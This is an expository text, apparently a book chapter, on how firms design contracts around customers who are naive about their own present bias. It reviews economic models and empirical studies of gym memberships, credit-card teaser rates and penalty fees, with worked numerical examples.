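Eliaz and Spiegler call a contract exploitative if the customer ends up paying more for what she does than she was willing to pay for it when she signed. In their general model, a customer's tastes are certain to change after signing, and her naivety is the probability she assigns to their staying the same. She signs an exploitative contract only because she believes she may well get a bargain, such as the free game, and a more naive customer finds that bargain even more attractive. Customers below a cut-off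 level of naivety therefore buy a contract that holds them to their original plan. Those above it sign exploitative contracts, and the firm's profit from them rises with their naivety. The firm has no reason to turn away the less naive customers, because the contract they buy offers no customer any gain and so does not draw the more naive away from the exploitative ones.

The promotion is in effect a bet on the visitor's behaviour, which she and the casino each expect to win. Eliaz and Spiegler use this to separate inconsistency from false belief. If the firm and the customer agree on the probability that her tastes will change, the firm can do no better than sell her a commitment, which doesn't exploit her, however inconsistent she is. If her preferences are consistent but she misjudges what she will want, a contract can still exploit her. In this model the profit comes from the disagreement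 over her future behaviour, and her inconsistency is one reason such a disagreement is likely.

The casino's standard fare looks exploitative, but the sophisticated visitor chooses it because its high prices help her limit her gambling. It charges $6 for a game that the promotion gives away, and $66 for eleven games that the promotion sells for $49.99. A regulator who abolished it would take away her protection. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a survey in which 29 per cent of borrowers deliberately chose a high-interest loan over a cheaper one, but we can't tell whether they wanted a commitment without knowing how they would have repaid the cheaper loan. Suspicious-looking gifts can also have ordinary explanations. A firm may use them to lure customers from a rival, and a casino's discounts for regular players may work like a frequent-flyer scheme.

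### Why no rival explains the trick

In the competitive gym example, both customers paid $1.80 and neither subsidised the other. They had the same β, so they behaved alike on the day and cost the firm the same. A subsidy arises when foresight changes what customers do, as when one of them cancels in time. If half the members of that service are naive and pay $120 each, and the service costs nothing to run, competing firms could give every new member $60. The naive member would end up $60 poorer, while the sophisticated one would keep her $60 and only have to make a phone call to cancel.

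An honest firm may not profit from warning naive customers about a rival's hidden charges. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why. Suppose a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests who didn't think about extras when booking spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing. Under competition, Hilton advertises the room at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras, and tells everyone about Hilton's charges. Hilton's guests now know to avoid those charges by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Hilton's room is then equivalent to a $90 room, which is still a better deal than Transparent's, so they stay with Hilton and Transparent gains no customers.

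Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because teaching a customer makes her less profitable to every firm, including the one that teaches her. The hotel guests in their model fail to think about the extras and don't have present bias, but the argument also applies to present-biased customers. Someone who learns that she puts off cancelling doesn't need an honest firm's subscription, because she can take another firm's free month and cancel by phone in time.

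The curse arises only if enough customers are naive to fund the low advertised price. If three guests in four are naive, the room costs $85. Naive guests pay $105 with the extras, while sophisticated guests avoid the extras and face a total of $95, including the inconvenience, which is less than Transparent's $100. If only four in ten are naive, the room has to cost $92, and the total for guests who avoid the extras rises to $102. The threshold share of naive guests is the inconvenience of avoiding the charge, valued at $10, divided by the $20 charge, or one half. Below that share, firms do better to cut the charge to $10 and publish it.

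Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers also learn, paying fewer extra bank fees the longer they have held an account. They expect any particular hidden charge to fade over time, but new customers keep arriving, others forget, and firms invent new charges.

*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what happens when firms can recognise naive customers. In one example, a bank charges for the account and for each dollar of overdraft. At any given fee, some customers overdraw by $2 more than the others. If these heavy users are four in ten customers and the bank is a monopolist, it charges 80 cents per dollar overdrawn. The fee is the same whether the extra overdrafts are convenient for them or are mistakes, such as badly timed bills, so here too the price alone is not evidence of exploitation.

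The difference shows when the bank learns who the heavy users are. If they value the convenience, the bank drops the overdraft fee and charges them more for the account. If they are making mistakes, they won't pay more for the account, so the bank raises their overdraft fee to $2, the highest the model allows.

When banks compete, naive customers' fees pay for a cheaper account, and identifying these customers leaves both them and sophisticated customers worse off. By Heidhues and Kőszegi's formulas, the account is worth $5.32 to a sophisticated customer and $3.72 to a naive one when the bank can't tell them apart, but $5 and $3 when it can. The sophisticated customer loses her subsidy. The naive customer's fees come back to her as a sign-up gift, but the overdraft fee deters her from useful overdrafts. Banks make no profit in either case.

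The subsidy also brings in people who should not be customers, as with the $100 service that is worth only $80. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015) try to estimate this loss in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*. Card issuers earned about $932 in 2009 from each household with a card. If households expected to pay nothing, and raising the annual fee from $0 to $90 would shrink the market by about 10 per cent, the surplus of cards would cost society $466 a year per household with a card. The figure halves if demand is half as responsive, and they know of no study that measures how responsive it is. Their main case also implies that nobody values a credit card at more than it costs to provide, which is hard to believe. The calculation therefore shows only that the loss could be large.

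### Customers who mean to switch next month

In all these models, firms compete hard for the customer when she signs. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2021) argue in *Procrastination Markets* that a customer who puts off switching can weaken competition at signing too.

Suppose an electricity customer has a β of ½, so she gives the future half the weight of the present, and finds switching as unpleasant as losing $30. Power costs nothing to supply, and every rival offers it free. If she gets one offer, at the start of the year, she weighs $30 now against half of the annual bill, so her supplier can charge up to $60 for the year before she leaves. If she gets offers regularly, she can also put off switching until the next one. She waits as long as half of ($30 plus the bill until then) is no more than $30, so the supplier can charge up to $30 between one offer and the next.

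| Offers per year | Highest annual bill at which she stays |
|---|---|
| 1 | $60 |
| 2 | $60 |
| 4 | $120 |
| 12 | $360 |

Heidhues and colleagues call this a "competition paradox". More rivals or more advertising shorten the wait until the next offer, which makes it easier to put off switching. The supplier can then charge more, up to whatever cap applies, and the higher profits attract more firms and more advertising. In this model, making switching easier would help the customer. Showing her more offers at the same time would make no difference, and showing her offers more often could raise the price.

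When she chooses her first supplier, a small price cut hardly matters to her, because she thinks she will soon move to something better. A firm may therefore do better to keep its price high and hope she picks it by chance, provided that a small enough share of the firms reach her at that stage. Sign-up bonuses can make matters worse. Suppose two firms each offer a bonus that a customer can collect only once. She plans to collect both and end up with the cheaper supplier, so she starts with the more expensive one and then never gets round to leaving.

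Heidhues and colleagues chose their assumptions so that competition fails completely, and they say that in natural variants competition is weak but not absent. The result doesn't require complete naivety or, strictly, present bias. People who underestimate how troublesome a later switch will be, or who trust their memory too much, would behave in much the same way. Evidence that customers stay with expensive suppliers therefore cannot show which of these mistakes they are making.

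### What longer contracts change

Models of contracts with present-biased customers generally have only three periods, but a real contract may run for years. Gottlieb and Zhang found that the customer's loss shrinks as the contract gets longer, and extending their square-root example shows by how much. With three periods, the naive customer's long-run satisfaction is 3.8 per cent below the best she could have had. With twelve, she consumes equal amounts until the last period, when she gets a quarter as much, and the loss is 1 per cent. With 365, the loss is about 0.03 per cent. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) later pointed out in *Corrigendum* that the model may have no equilibrium, and gave conditions under which it has one; the result holds whenever an equilibrium exists.

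The length of the contract also changes the value of a right to leave. In a short contract, this right can help a strongly present-biased customer, because firms will not lend much to someone who can walk away from the debt. In a long enough contract, it cannot improve on full commitment, which already comes close to her long-run optimum. These results still hold when the market includes sophisticated customers, since Gottlieb and Zhang prove that each type gets the same contract as it would if firms could tell the types apart.

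In contracts over effort, by contrast, the firm offers a plan under which the customer does all the work in the immediate future, and in each period she puts some of it off until the next. How much she puts off depends on her short-run impatience, βδ, in every period, not just the last, so the loss doesn't shrink as the number of periods grows.

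## Gym memberships

Gyms record both what members pay and how often they come, so researchers can compare the contract each member chose with how much she used it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier made this comparison for 7,752 people who joined one of three New England clubs from April 1997 onwards. The records run to July 2000 at one club and to February 2001 at the other two. They are unusually accurate because members handed in their cards at the front desk and an employee swiped them during the workout.

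At the two more expensive clubs, a newcomer could choose from this menu:

| Contract | Price | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $70 to $85 a month, visits free | Renews until she cancels in person or in writing |
| Annual | Ten monthly fees in advance (usually $850), visits free | Expires after 12 months unless she signs again |
| Ten-visit pass | $100 | After ten visits |
| Single visit | $12 | Same day |

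The third club had the same menu at lower prices. Everyone in the study had chosen one of the two flat fees, and 89 per cent had started with the monthly contract. Of 97 clubs around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. DellaVigna and Malmendier's pricing model predicts free visits and automatic renewal for present-biased customers.

### The price of a visit

Half the members belonged through an employer, which often paid part of the fee. To study people who spent their own money, DellaVigna and Malmendier selected the 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month on average. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 a month and visited 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit, compared with the $10 a visit they would have paid with passes. Four in five would have spent less on passes for the same number of visits. The median member paid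 $21.89 a visit, while the 10% who paid least per visit paid less than $7.73. The 145 unsubsidized annual members with a complete first-year record paid $15.22 a visit.

The study also adds up the cost of the entire membership for unsubsidised members who joined before October 1997. Those who began with a monthly contract spent $1,423 on average and would have saved $614 by buying passes instead. Those who began with an annual contract lost nothing on average. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute the difference to the annual contract's expiry date, which ended the memberships of people who had stopped going.

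They regard $614 as an underestimate, because a member who paid by the visit could also skip visits that were not worth $10 to her. That is right for a member without present bias. But a present-biased member already skips workouts that her long-run preferences favor, and a $10 charge would make her skip more. Judged by those preferences, the free visits did her some good, so her true loss may be smaller than $614.

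The flat fee would have made sense for someone who expected to come about twice as often. The clubs had not asked their members what they expected, so in August 2002 DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 health-club users in a shopping mall in Walnut Creek, California. On average, they expected to make 9.50 visits the following month, which at $75 a month comes to about $8 a visit. The New England members made 4.17 visits a month. Nobody recorded how often the 48 Californians went, but attendance in New England varied little, staying below 4.75 visits a month in 23 of 24 groups sorted by sex, age and club.

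The interviewers also asked the 48 interviewees to imagine that they expected to go to the gym five times a month, and to choose between a $70 monthly fee and passes at $10 a visit. Thirty chose the passes. The other 18 chose the monthly fee, which would have cost them $20 a month more, so a wrong forecast of attendance cannot be the only reason people like flat fees.

### After the last visit

Monthly members also kept paying after they had stopped going. On average, 2.31 full calendar months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. For one member in five, the gap was at least four months. These figures come from unsubsidised members who had paid no joining fee, so they had little reason to keep a membership in case they wanted to return.

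The count leaves out part-months, which makes it too low, but the clubs' cancellation deadline raises it. A member who cancelled after the 10th had to pay for the following month, so someone who made her last visit on 20 March and cancelled the next day would count as a month late. The deadline may account for up to one of the 2.31 months. Few people seem to know about such deadlines. In *Overestimating Self-Control*, an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) matched 20 of the people from the mall to clubs with a deadline, and only one person knew the date.

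Members who started with a monthly contract were more likely to stay than those who started with an annual one, even though the monthly contract was easier to leave. Among 4,962 members who joined early enough to be followed for 15 months, 39.8 per cent of those who started with an annual contract were still enrolled in the fifteenth month. For those who started with a monthly contract, the share was 4.8 percentage points higher. After adjusting for age, sex, employer and date of joining, the difference was 6.6 points, which makes monthly members about 17 per cent more likely to stay.

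One would expect the opposite, because monthly members pay a fifth more over a year than annual members for the freedom to leave. Annual members were also keener, coming 10 per cent more often in their second to fourth months. By the twenty-seventh month, the adjusted gap had shrunk to 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Attendance followed a similar pattern. If people who seldom come leave first, average attendance among those who remain should rise. Annual members who renewed averaged 5.98 visits a month in their second year, compared with 4.36 for the whole group in the first, although the second-year figure is based on only 35 people. Among unsubsidised monthly members, the average fell from 4.36 visits in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six.

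### Rival explanations

DellaVigna and Malmendier compare several explanations with these results. The table leaves out the higher attendance of annual members and its rise in their second year, because every explanation allows for both.

| Result | Dislike of paying per visit | Deliberate commitment | Forgetting | Sales pressure | Overestimated self-control or efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
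| More than $17 a visit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasts twice as high as attendance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two months' delay in cancelling | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly members stay longer | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Monthly members' attendance falls | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those who overpay most cancel latest | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some people dislike paying per visit, but that dislike would have to be strong to explain why they choose a monthly membership over passes. In the first six months, the average monthly member paid about $32 a month more than her visits would have cost with passes, and buying a pass took only a few minutes. The dislike also gives her no reason to stay longer on a monthly contract than on an annual one, since neither charges per visit.

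Deliberate commitment explains the price better, since a sophisticated member may pay extra for a contract that makes each visit free in order to get herself to the gym. But she would forecast her attendance correctly and would not take two months to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate how long she would wait if she valued avoiding the trouble of cancelling at $15 on average, with that value varying by about $2 from day to day, and the unneeded contract cost her $1 a day. With a β of 0.8 she cancels after about five days, and even with a β of 0.5 she takes fewer than 15 days.

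Under the same assumptions, a naive member with a β of 0.7 waits more than 60 days to cancel. She expects to cancel as soon as the trouble of cancelling falls below about $15.40, which happens on more than half of all days. But when the day comes, she cancels only if the trouble is below about $10.80, which happens roughly once in two months. The match with the data depends on the trouble being nearly the same every day. If it varied by $7 instead of $2, she would soon have an easy day and cancel within about a week.

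Forgetting explains the late cancellations well. Someone who forgets about her membership keeps paying under a monthly contract, while an annual contract expires unless she renews it. Someone who knew she was forgetful would avoid automatic renewal, so this explanation also requires people to overestimate their memory. Forgetting doesn't explain why members overpaid in their first months, when they were still going to the gym.

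Sales staff had a motive to recommend flat fees and may not have mentioned the passes. DellaVigna and Malmendier tested this with 1,566 monthly members who had a particular health insurer. The insurer listed two offers together, 20 per cent off a flat fee or visits at $6 each, so anyone who claimed the discount had presumably seen the alternative. They still paid $10.31 a visit. Ignorance of the cheaper option therefore doesn't explain their choice, although staff may have talked them into the more expensive one. Sales pressure is a less convincing explanation for late cancellation, because members could cancel by letter, and it cannot explain why people in a mall overestimated their attendance.

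The remaining explanation is overconfidence, which need not concern self-control. A member without any present bias may overestimate how organised she will be, and so overestimate both how often she will visit and how promptly she will cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this fits their results equally well. In the earlier version they point out one difference, that such a member would see no use in a commitment device. A member who is fully naive about her present bias wouldn't either, so the difference helps only to identify people who are partly aware of theirs.

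Overconfidence is the only single explanation that fits every row of the table, but two of the others could both be true. If some members chose a flat fee to commit themselves to going and later forgot to cancel, we would see high prices per visit, late cancellations, longer stays and falling attendance. The remaining evidence against this combination is the forecasts of 48 people who belonged to other clubs, and a correlation of about 0.19 between overpaying for visits and cancelling late. A better test would need forecasts and attendance records from the same people.

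### Forecasts and visits from the same people

Garon, Masse and Michaud (2014), in *Health Club Attendance, Expectations and Self-control*, compared how often gym members expected to go with how often they went. They studied nearly 1,500 people who joined a chain of 14 clubs in Montreal in September 2011. On the sign-up form, 963 of them said how often they expected to come, and the average was 3.0 visits a week. Over the following year, members averaged 1.37 visits a week. Based on their own forecasts, 98 per cent had been right to buy a membership instead of paying $14.95 a visit.

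Judged by their actual visits, 41 or 48 per cent of the members had chosen wrongly (the paper gives both figures), with a median loss of $229 or $262. But the members who had chosen correctly saved an average of $446.50, while the others lost an average of $277. Across both groups, the average member gained roughly $100 to $150 from her membership, assuming she would have come as often at $14.95 a visit.

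The Montreal members overestimated their attendance by about as much as the New England members appear to have, judging by the comparison with the Californians, but on average they did not lose money by it. The difference was in the prices, since a Montreal membership at the median fee of $39.10 a month paid for itself after 2.6 visits a month, compared with about eight in New England. People lose money from a wrong forecast only when it leads them to sign a contract they would otherwise have refused.

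Garon and colleagues also asked members whether they tended to put off training or had trouble keeping it up. Those who reported such problems came about 20 per cent less often than the others, but expected to come almost as often. Like partially naive people, they knew about their weakness but made little allowance for it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *Can financial incentives help people trying to establish new habits?*, found a similar gap between planned and actual visits among new members of an American gym. Members planned three visits a week, but made two in their first week and were down to one by the end of the second month. An offer of $30 or $60 for nine visits in six weeks had little effect, perhaps because members assumed that they would make nine visits anyway.

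When nothing is at stake, people may forecast the gym attendance they hope for, so Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tied money to some of their subjects' forecasts. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym, and analysed 111 of them. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit in the first week. A randomly chosen half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for the next four weeks. Subjects forecast their attendance over five later weeks, once just before this four-week period and again just after it.

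Acland and Levy showed each subject coupons that would pay her between $1 and $7 for every day she went to the gym in a given week. She chose between each coupon and various fixed sums, all payable after that week so that impatience would not affect her choice. A subject who valued a $2 coupon at $8 presumably expected to go four times. Each subject also said how often she would go in a week with the coupon and in a week without one. Later Acland and Levy gave each subject one of the coupons as a surprise, which let them compare her forecasts with her attendance under the same reward.

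The subjects predicted too many visits at every level of reward, typically by one or two a week. Their forecasts were 2.5 to 5.5 times their actual attendance before the paid month and 2 to 4 times after it. In the first session, they expected to make about 1.6 visits in a week without a coupon and 4.7 with a $5 coupon. Sophisticated people would have predicted correctly on average, however present-biased they were. They might also have valued the coupons at more than the expected payout, because the coupons would motivate them to exercise, but these subjects generally valued them at slightly less.

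This experiment also addresses a selection problem in the club data. Suppose people's forecasts of their own attendance are right on average but vary widely. Those who guess too high will tend to buy memberships and those who guess too low will tend to buy passes, so a researcher who sees only the members will overstate how optimistic people are. Acland and Levy's subjects had not chosen a contract, and they still overestimated their attendance.

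Present bias may not explain all of the overestimate. Forecasts fell by about 0.7 visits a week between the two sessions. This was not because the later session was closer to the weeks in question, since forecasts made five weeks ahead fell just as much. Acland and Levy suggest that students overestimate their free time at the start of term. They estimate naivety at 0.67, which means that someone with a true β of 0.7 would expect a β of 0.9. This estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that the errors fit a model of naive present bias.

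The subjects also seem to have made one mistake in the other direction, by failing to foresee that exercise would become a habit. Those who had been offered the $100 went to the gym about 0.19 times a week more than the rest over the following two months, though this effect largely disappeared after the winter break. During the paid month, they lowered their forecasts for weeks without a coupon by 0.42 visits less than the other group did, as if they had only then noticed the habit forming. Acland and Levy interpret this as projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's tastes will stay as they are now. This bias may explain why gyms don't sell contracts that help people form a habit, since customers would see little value in them.

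Even long-standing gym members can overestimate how often they will go. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023) studied 1,247 people at a gym in the American Midwest who had been members for 998 days on average. They asked members how many days they had gone in the past 100 and how many they would go in the next four weeks. Card swipes showed that the members overestimated both. Those who most exaggerated their past attendance also tended to be the most optimistic about the future.

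Sial and colleagues estimate that members with the more flattering memories were aware of only about a quarter of their present bias, while the others were aware of half. The two groups had almost exactly the same degree of present bias (β). Excessive optimism about free time or about the inconvenience of getting to the gym could not explain all the results. In a later version, Sial and colleagues (2024) show that people who remember their visits better than the days they stayed at home can remain overoptimistic in the long run. But flattering memories may not cause naivety, since a wish to think well of oneself could produce both.

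### What the clubs earned

None of these studies measures a gym's profit from a naive member. DellaVigna and Malmendier have data on payments but not on the cost of serving a visit or recruiting a member, and the clubs did not track attendance by people who bought passes. The $614 is what a member would have saved with passes, not the club's extra profit, because she might have come less often or given up sooner if she had paid for each visit. We also cannot divide the clubs' income between naive members, sophisticated members and people who forgot to cancel, because we have no measure of each member's β or of what she believed it to be.

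It is also unclear how much of the money the clubs kept. The most frequent visitors paid less per visit than the price of a pass, and the fees of absent members may have helped keep their price per visit low. Competition could also have led clubs to pass some of the gain on to customers, since the United States had nearly 17,000 clubs in 2001 and few companies operated in more than ten states.

An overoptimistic member may be worth less to a club in the long run than her first contract suggests. In Montreal no contract renewed automatically, and only 31 per cent of members signed up again. Garon and colleagues find that the members who had most overestimated their attendance were the least likely to renew, and calculate that an average overestimate lowers the renewal rate by about 9 percentage points. They suggest that these members had learned about themselves. But the measure of overestimation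 depends partly on actual attendance, and people who seldom go to a gym have reason to leave whatever they had expected.

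## Teaser rates and penalties in consumer credit

A credit-card customer who accepts a very low rate that soon expires may be optimistic about how quickly she will repay, since the offer is the better deal only for someone who will repay quickly. A gym member shows similar optimism when she pays for visits she never makes.

### Six offers by post

In 1995 a large American card issuer tested teaser rates on 600,000 people, who did not know they were in a trial. The issuer divided them at random into six equal groups and mailed each group a different introductory offer. After the introductory period, every card charged 16 per cent. *Consumer Time Inconsistency* (Shui and Ausubel, 2004) analyses the results, and *Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market* (Shui, 2004) describes them in more detail. The last column gives the annual rate that customers actually paid on their debt.

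| Introductory offer | Share who accepted | Rate actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% for 6 months | 1.07% | 10.23% |
| 5.9% for 6 months | 0.90% | 11.35% |
| 6.9% for 6 months | 0.69% | 11.86% |
| 7.9% for 6 months | 0.65% | 12.35% |
| 6.9% for 9 months | 0.99% | 9.23% |
| 7.9% for 12 months | 0.94% | 8.32% |

The 4.9 per cent offer attracted 1,073 people and the twelve-month offer 944, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Yet a borrower with the average debt of $2,500 paid about $50 a year more in interest with the 4.9 per cent card than with the twelve-month card. Shui also recalculated what each customer with the 4.9 per cent card would have paid on the twelve-month terms. Forty-two per cent would have saved more than $10 and 26 per cent more than $40, while 21 per cent would have paid more.

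The short offer would have suited people whose debts shrank fast. Someone who owes $2,500 for the first six months saves $37.50 by paying 4.9 instead of 7.9 per cent. Over the next six months she pays 16 instead of 7.9 per cent, which cancels the saving if she owes more than about $930 on average. But the median debt among borrowers stayed at around $2,000 for two years. About 60 per cent of customers borrowed during the introductory period, and over 35 per cent were still borrowing after two years.

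Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Any one customer may plan to repay and then lose her job, but if thousands of people forecast their debts correctly on average, the cheaper offer should attract more of them. Poor arithmetic is harder to rule out. Recipients ranked the four six-month offers correctly, but for that they only had to see that 4.9 is less than 5.9. To compare 4.9 per cent for six months with 7.9 per cent for twelve, they also had to forecast their debt and take account of the 16 per cent rate. They may have given too little weight to the length of the offer, though they did not ignore it, since 7.9 per cent attracted 46 per cent more people when it lasted twelve months instead of six. Nobody asked them how much they expected to borrow, though researchers have since asked payday borrowers that question.

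The evidence for a mistake also comes from only about 1% of recipients, those who responded to the offer. Each recipient saw only one offer, and one group accepted 129 more offers than the other.

### Did the customers misjudge themselves?

Shui fitted three models to the acceptances and to two years of debts. In one, customers discount at a constant rate. In the other two, they have present bias, and are fully sophisticated about it in one model and fully naive in the other. All three allow for unexpected changes in income and for the trouble of switching cards, which varies from quarter to quarter.

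| Model | β | Average cost of switching | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discounting | 1 | $861 | 6.05 |
| Sophisticated | 0.79 | $146 | 2.52 |
| Naive | 0.82 | $163 | 2.82 |

The model with constant discounting fits much worse than the other two. It can account for people's preference for the short offer only if they are very patient, but patient people pay off their debts. The model predicts that average debt falls from $3,500 to $900 over the two years, but actual debt stayed close to $2,600. Making customers more impatient only on the day they accept the card does not improve the fit.

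The naive and sophisticated models fit about equally well, because with a β near 0.8 they predict similar behaviour. They differ in why a customer takes the short offer, as Shui's three-period example shows. Suppose a customer earns $10,000 in each period and has a β of 0.82. She can choose between a card that charges 5 per cent in the first period and 20 per cent in the second, and one that charges 10 per cent in both.

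The naive customer takes the teaser card. She borrows $207 and expects to have $312 in savings by the end of the second period, but ends that period $135 in debt. The sophisticated customer takes the same card as a commitment device, because the 20 per cent rate will restrain her. She borrows $199 and then $131, and knows that her second debt would be $347 at a steady 10 per cent. Both customers pay more interest than they would on the same debts with the steady-rate card, but the sophisticated customer pays it in return for the restraint.

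The mailing is therefore better evidence of present bias than of naivety. However, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) calculated that many households are worse off for having a credit card. A sophisticated household in that position would refuse the card, so there is reason to suspect naivety as well.

Even the two better models are approximations. They assume that all customers have the same preferences, and they predict that nearly everyone borrows at first, but at least a third of customers did not. A statistical test rejects all three models, but with so many observations it would reject almost any simple model.

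Customers also failed to move their debts when the teaser rate ended. Similar households received at least three new card offers a month, typically at 5.9 per cent for six months. Moving a $2,000 debt to such a card would have saved about $100. Heidhues and colleagues list credit cards among the markets where customers stay with a bad contract, perhaps because they procrastinate. But each of Shui's models can explain why people stayed only if switching had a substantial cost. If that cost averages about $150 and varies as Shui assumes, a saving of $100 exceeds it in only about one of every three quarters. Staying with an expensive card is therefore weak evidence of present bias on its own.

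### A loan designed around a wrong forecast

The issuer in the trial varied only the teaser rate and how long it lasted. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, ask what loan competing lenders would design if they could choose every term. In their model, discussed earlier, a naive borrower loses even though lenders make no profit.

A borrower receives c dollars now and repays q next month and r the month after. The burden of repaying x dollars is k(x), which grows faster than x. When she signs, she values the loan at c − k(q) − k(r). She gives both repayments full weight because the benefit of what she is borrowing for, such as a home or a durable good, also comes later. Next month, she will choose the repayment plan with the smallest k(q) + β·k(r). At signing, she expects to weight the later repayment by β̂, which is higher than β. Money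 costs the lender nothing, and once the borrower has signed, she can't default or borrow from anyone else.

The lender writes two repayment plans into the contract, one to attract her and one that she will actually follow:

1. The attractive plan puts the whole repayment, q̂, in the first month. At signing, she minds a burden equally in either month, so this does not put her off. When the first month comes, however, she minds an immediate burden more than a later one and is tempted to delay.
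2. The other plan lets her delay part of the repayment at a high price. The lender sets that price so that she is only just willing to pay it, which means that k(q) + β·k(r) equals k(q̂).
3. Lenders compete by offering larger loans, until the loan equals what she will really repay, q + r.

The lender profits most when the earlier repayment q and the later repayment r satisfy k′(q) = 1 and k′(r) = 1/β, where k′ is the burden of one more dollar and β < 1 is the weight the borrower gives future burdens relative to present ones. The later repayment is too large by the borrower's standard at signing, because the lender sets it to match her impatience in the first month.

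Suppose k(x) = x²/1000, so that the last dollar of a $500 repayment is as unpleasant as a dollar of spending is pleasant. A sophisticated borrower would take $1,000 and commit to repaying $500 in each of the two months. The loan would be worth $1,000 − $250 − $250 = $500 to her.

Now suppose that her β is 0.8 but she thinks it is 0.81. The lender offers her $1,125, which she can repay with either $750 next month, or $500 next month and $625 the month after. The $750 has a burden of 562.5. She expects the two-payment plan to feel like a burden of 250 + 0.81 × 390.6, or 566.4, so she is sure she will pay the $750. By that forecast, the loan is worth $562.50 to her, more than the sophisticated borrower's contract.

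When the month comes, the delayed plan feels like 250 + 0.8 × 390.6, or 562.5. This leaves her indifferent, so the lender can get her to delay by making it slightly cheaper. She puts off $250 and pays $625 for it a month later. The lender gets back the $1,125 it lent and makes no profit. By her long-run preferences, the loan is worth only $484 to her, $16 less than the sophisticated borrower's loan is worth to that borrower. Half of this loss comes from borrowing $125 too much and half from repaying in unequal instalments.

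| Borrower | Loan | Repayment she expects | Repayment she makes | Value she expects | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | $1,000 | $500 + $500 | $500 + $500 | $500 | $500 |
| β = 0.8, overestimated | $1,125 | $750 | $500 + $625 | $562.50 | $484 |
| β = 0.5, overestimated | $1,500 | $866 | $500 + $1,000 | $750 | $250 |

In this model, the borrower's loss depends on her true β, not on how far she misjudges it, so the table would be the same if the borrower with a β of 0.8 thought it was 1. In this example, she loses 3 per cent of the loan's value if her β is 0.8, which is close to Shui's estimates, and half of it if her β is 0.5. A small misjudgement therefore causes a large loss only if her present bias is strong.

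In this model, when lenders compete, the borrower is harmed only if she is present-biased and also wrong about her bias. If she has no present bias but misjudges how painful she will find it to repay next month, lenders still offer a contract that she will repay differently than she expects. But the repayment plan she ends up choosing is the best one by her long-run preferences, and she borrows the right amount. A sophisticated borrower with present bias also gets the best possible loan. With a monopolist, a false belief alone would be enough for the borrower to pay too much.

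### The penalty for a small delay

Heidhues and Kőszegi think real credit cards resemble this contract. A customer who pays her whole bill within the grace period gets free credit, and often cash back or free rental car insurance. Before the law changed, she typically owed interest on all her purchases if she left even $1 unpaid. Shops that sell on credit often charge no interest for six months, but if the customer hasn't finished paying by then, they charge it from the date of purchase. Someone who buys a television this way may choose the most expensive one she thinks she can pay off in time. If she is even slightly too optimistic, she will miss the deadline.

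They propose banning large penalties for small delays. In the numerical example, a lender could charge 25 per cent interest on whatever the borrower puts off. With a β of 0.8, she would then repay $1,000 in two equal instalments, because the interest exactly offsets her impatience. If she thought her β was 0.81, she would expect to repay $503 and then $497, so she would be wrong by only $3. A very naive borrower could still misjudge herself badly under such a contract, and might also need a cap on interest rates.

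Lenders often cannot tell who is naive, so sophisticated and naive borrowers with the same belief about themselves sign the same contract. The sophisticated ones use the cheap plan at the naive ones' expense. A ban on large penalties would end this subsidy. Since every borrower believes she is sophisticated, every borrower would prefer the market without the ban, even the naive ones it would help.

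An unexpected need for cash does not readily explain penalties unless the customer also makes a mistake. If people know that they may run short, a lender should sell them flexibility in advance, much as airlines sell expensive refundable tickets to business travellers. Such a loan would be expensive even if the borrower repaid early, but she could change the repayment dates cheaply. Credit cards are instead cheap for borrowers who repay early and expensive for those who delay. The penalties also don't seem designed to sort good credit risks from bad ones. If slow payers were simply worse risks, quick payers should be the most profitable customers, but card companies roughly break even on people who pay in full.

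The model fits mortgages less well. It matches American subprime loans, over half of which carried a penalty for early repayment, but many prime mortgages have equal monthly payments and little or no penalty. Heidhues and Kőszegi doubt that this is because prime borrowers are free of present bias. They suggest that these borrowers can borrow elsewhere so easily that no lender can hold them to a contract.

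### Who receives these offers

In *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2016) examined almost a million card offers that issuers mailed to American households between 1999 and 2011. They used education as a measure of financial sophistication and compared households of similar income, age and family status. Less educated households received more offers with low introductory rates and no annual fee, but with higher late fees, over-limit fees and penalty rates. Better educated households received more offers with an annual fee and a higher regular rate. The same bank sent different offers to the two groups.

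A longer version of the study, Ru and Schoar (2020), covers 1.3 million offers up to 2016 and also measures how the letters present their terms. More than 90 per cent of the offers gave the late fee, the over-limit fee or the penalty rate only on the back pages, usually in small type. Teaser rates were nearly always on the front in large type. Letters to less educated households used simpler language on the front pages and more complicated language on the back pages than letters to educated households did.

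The differences in price are small. People with graduate degrees were offered late fees 2 per cent lower and over-limit fees 4 per cent lower than people who had not finished high school, and were 11 per cent less likely to be offered a teaser rate. Two per cent of a $30 late fee is 60 cents. The amount a household paid would have depended much more on how often it incurred the fee, which a study of offers cannot measure.

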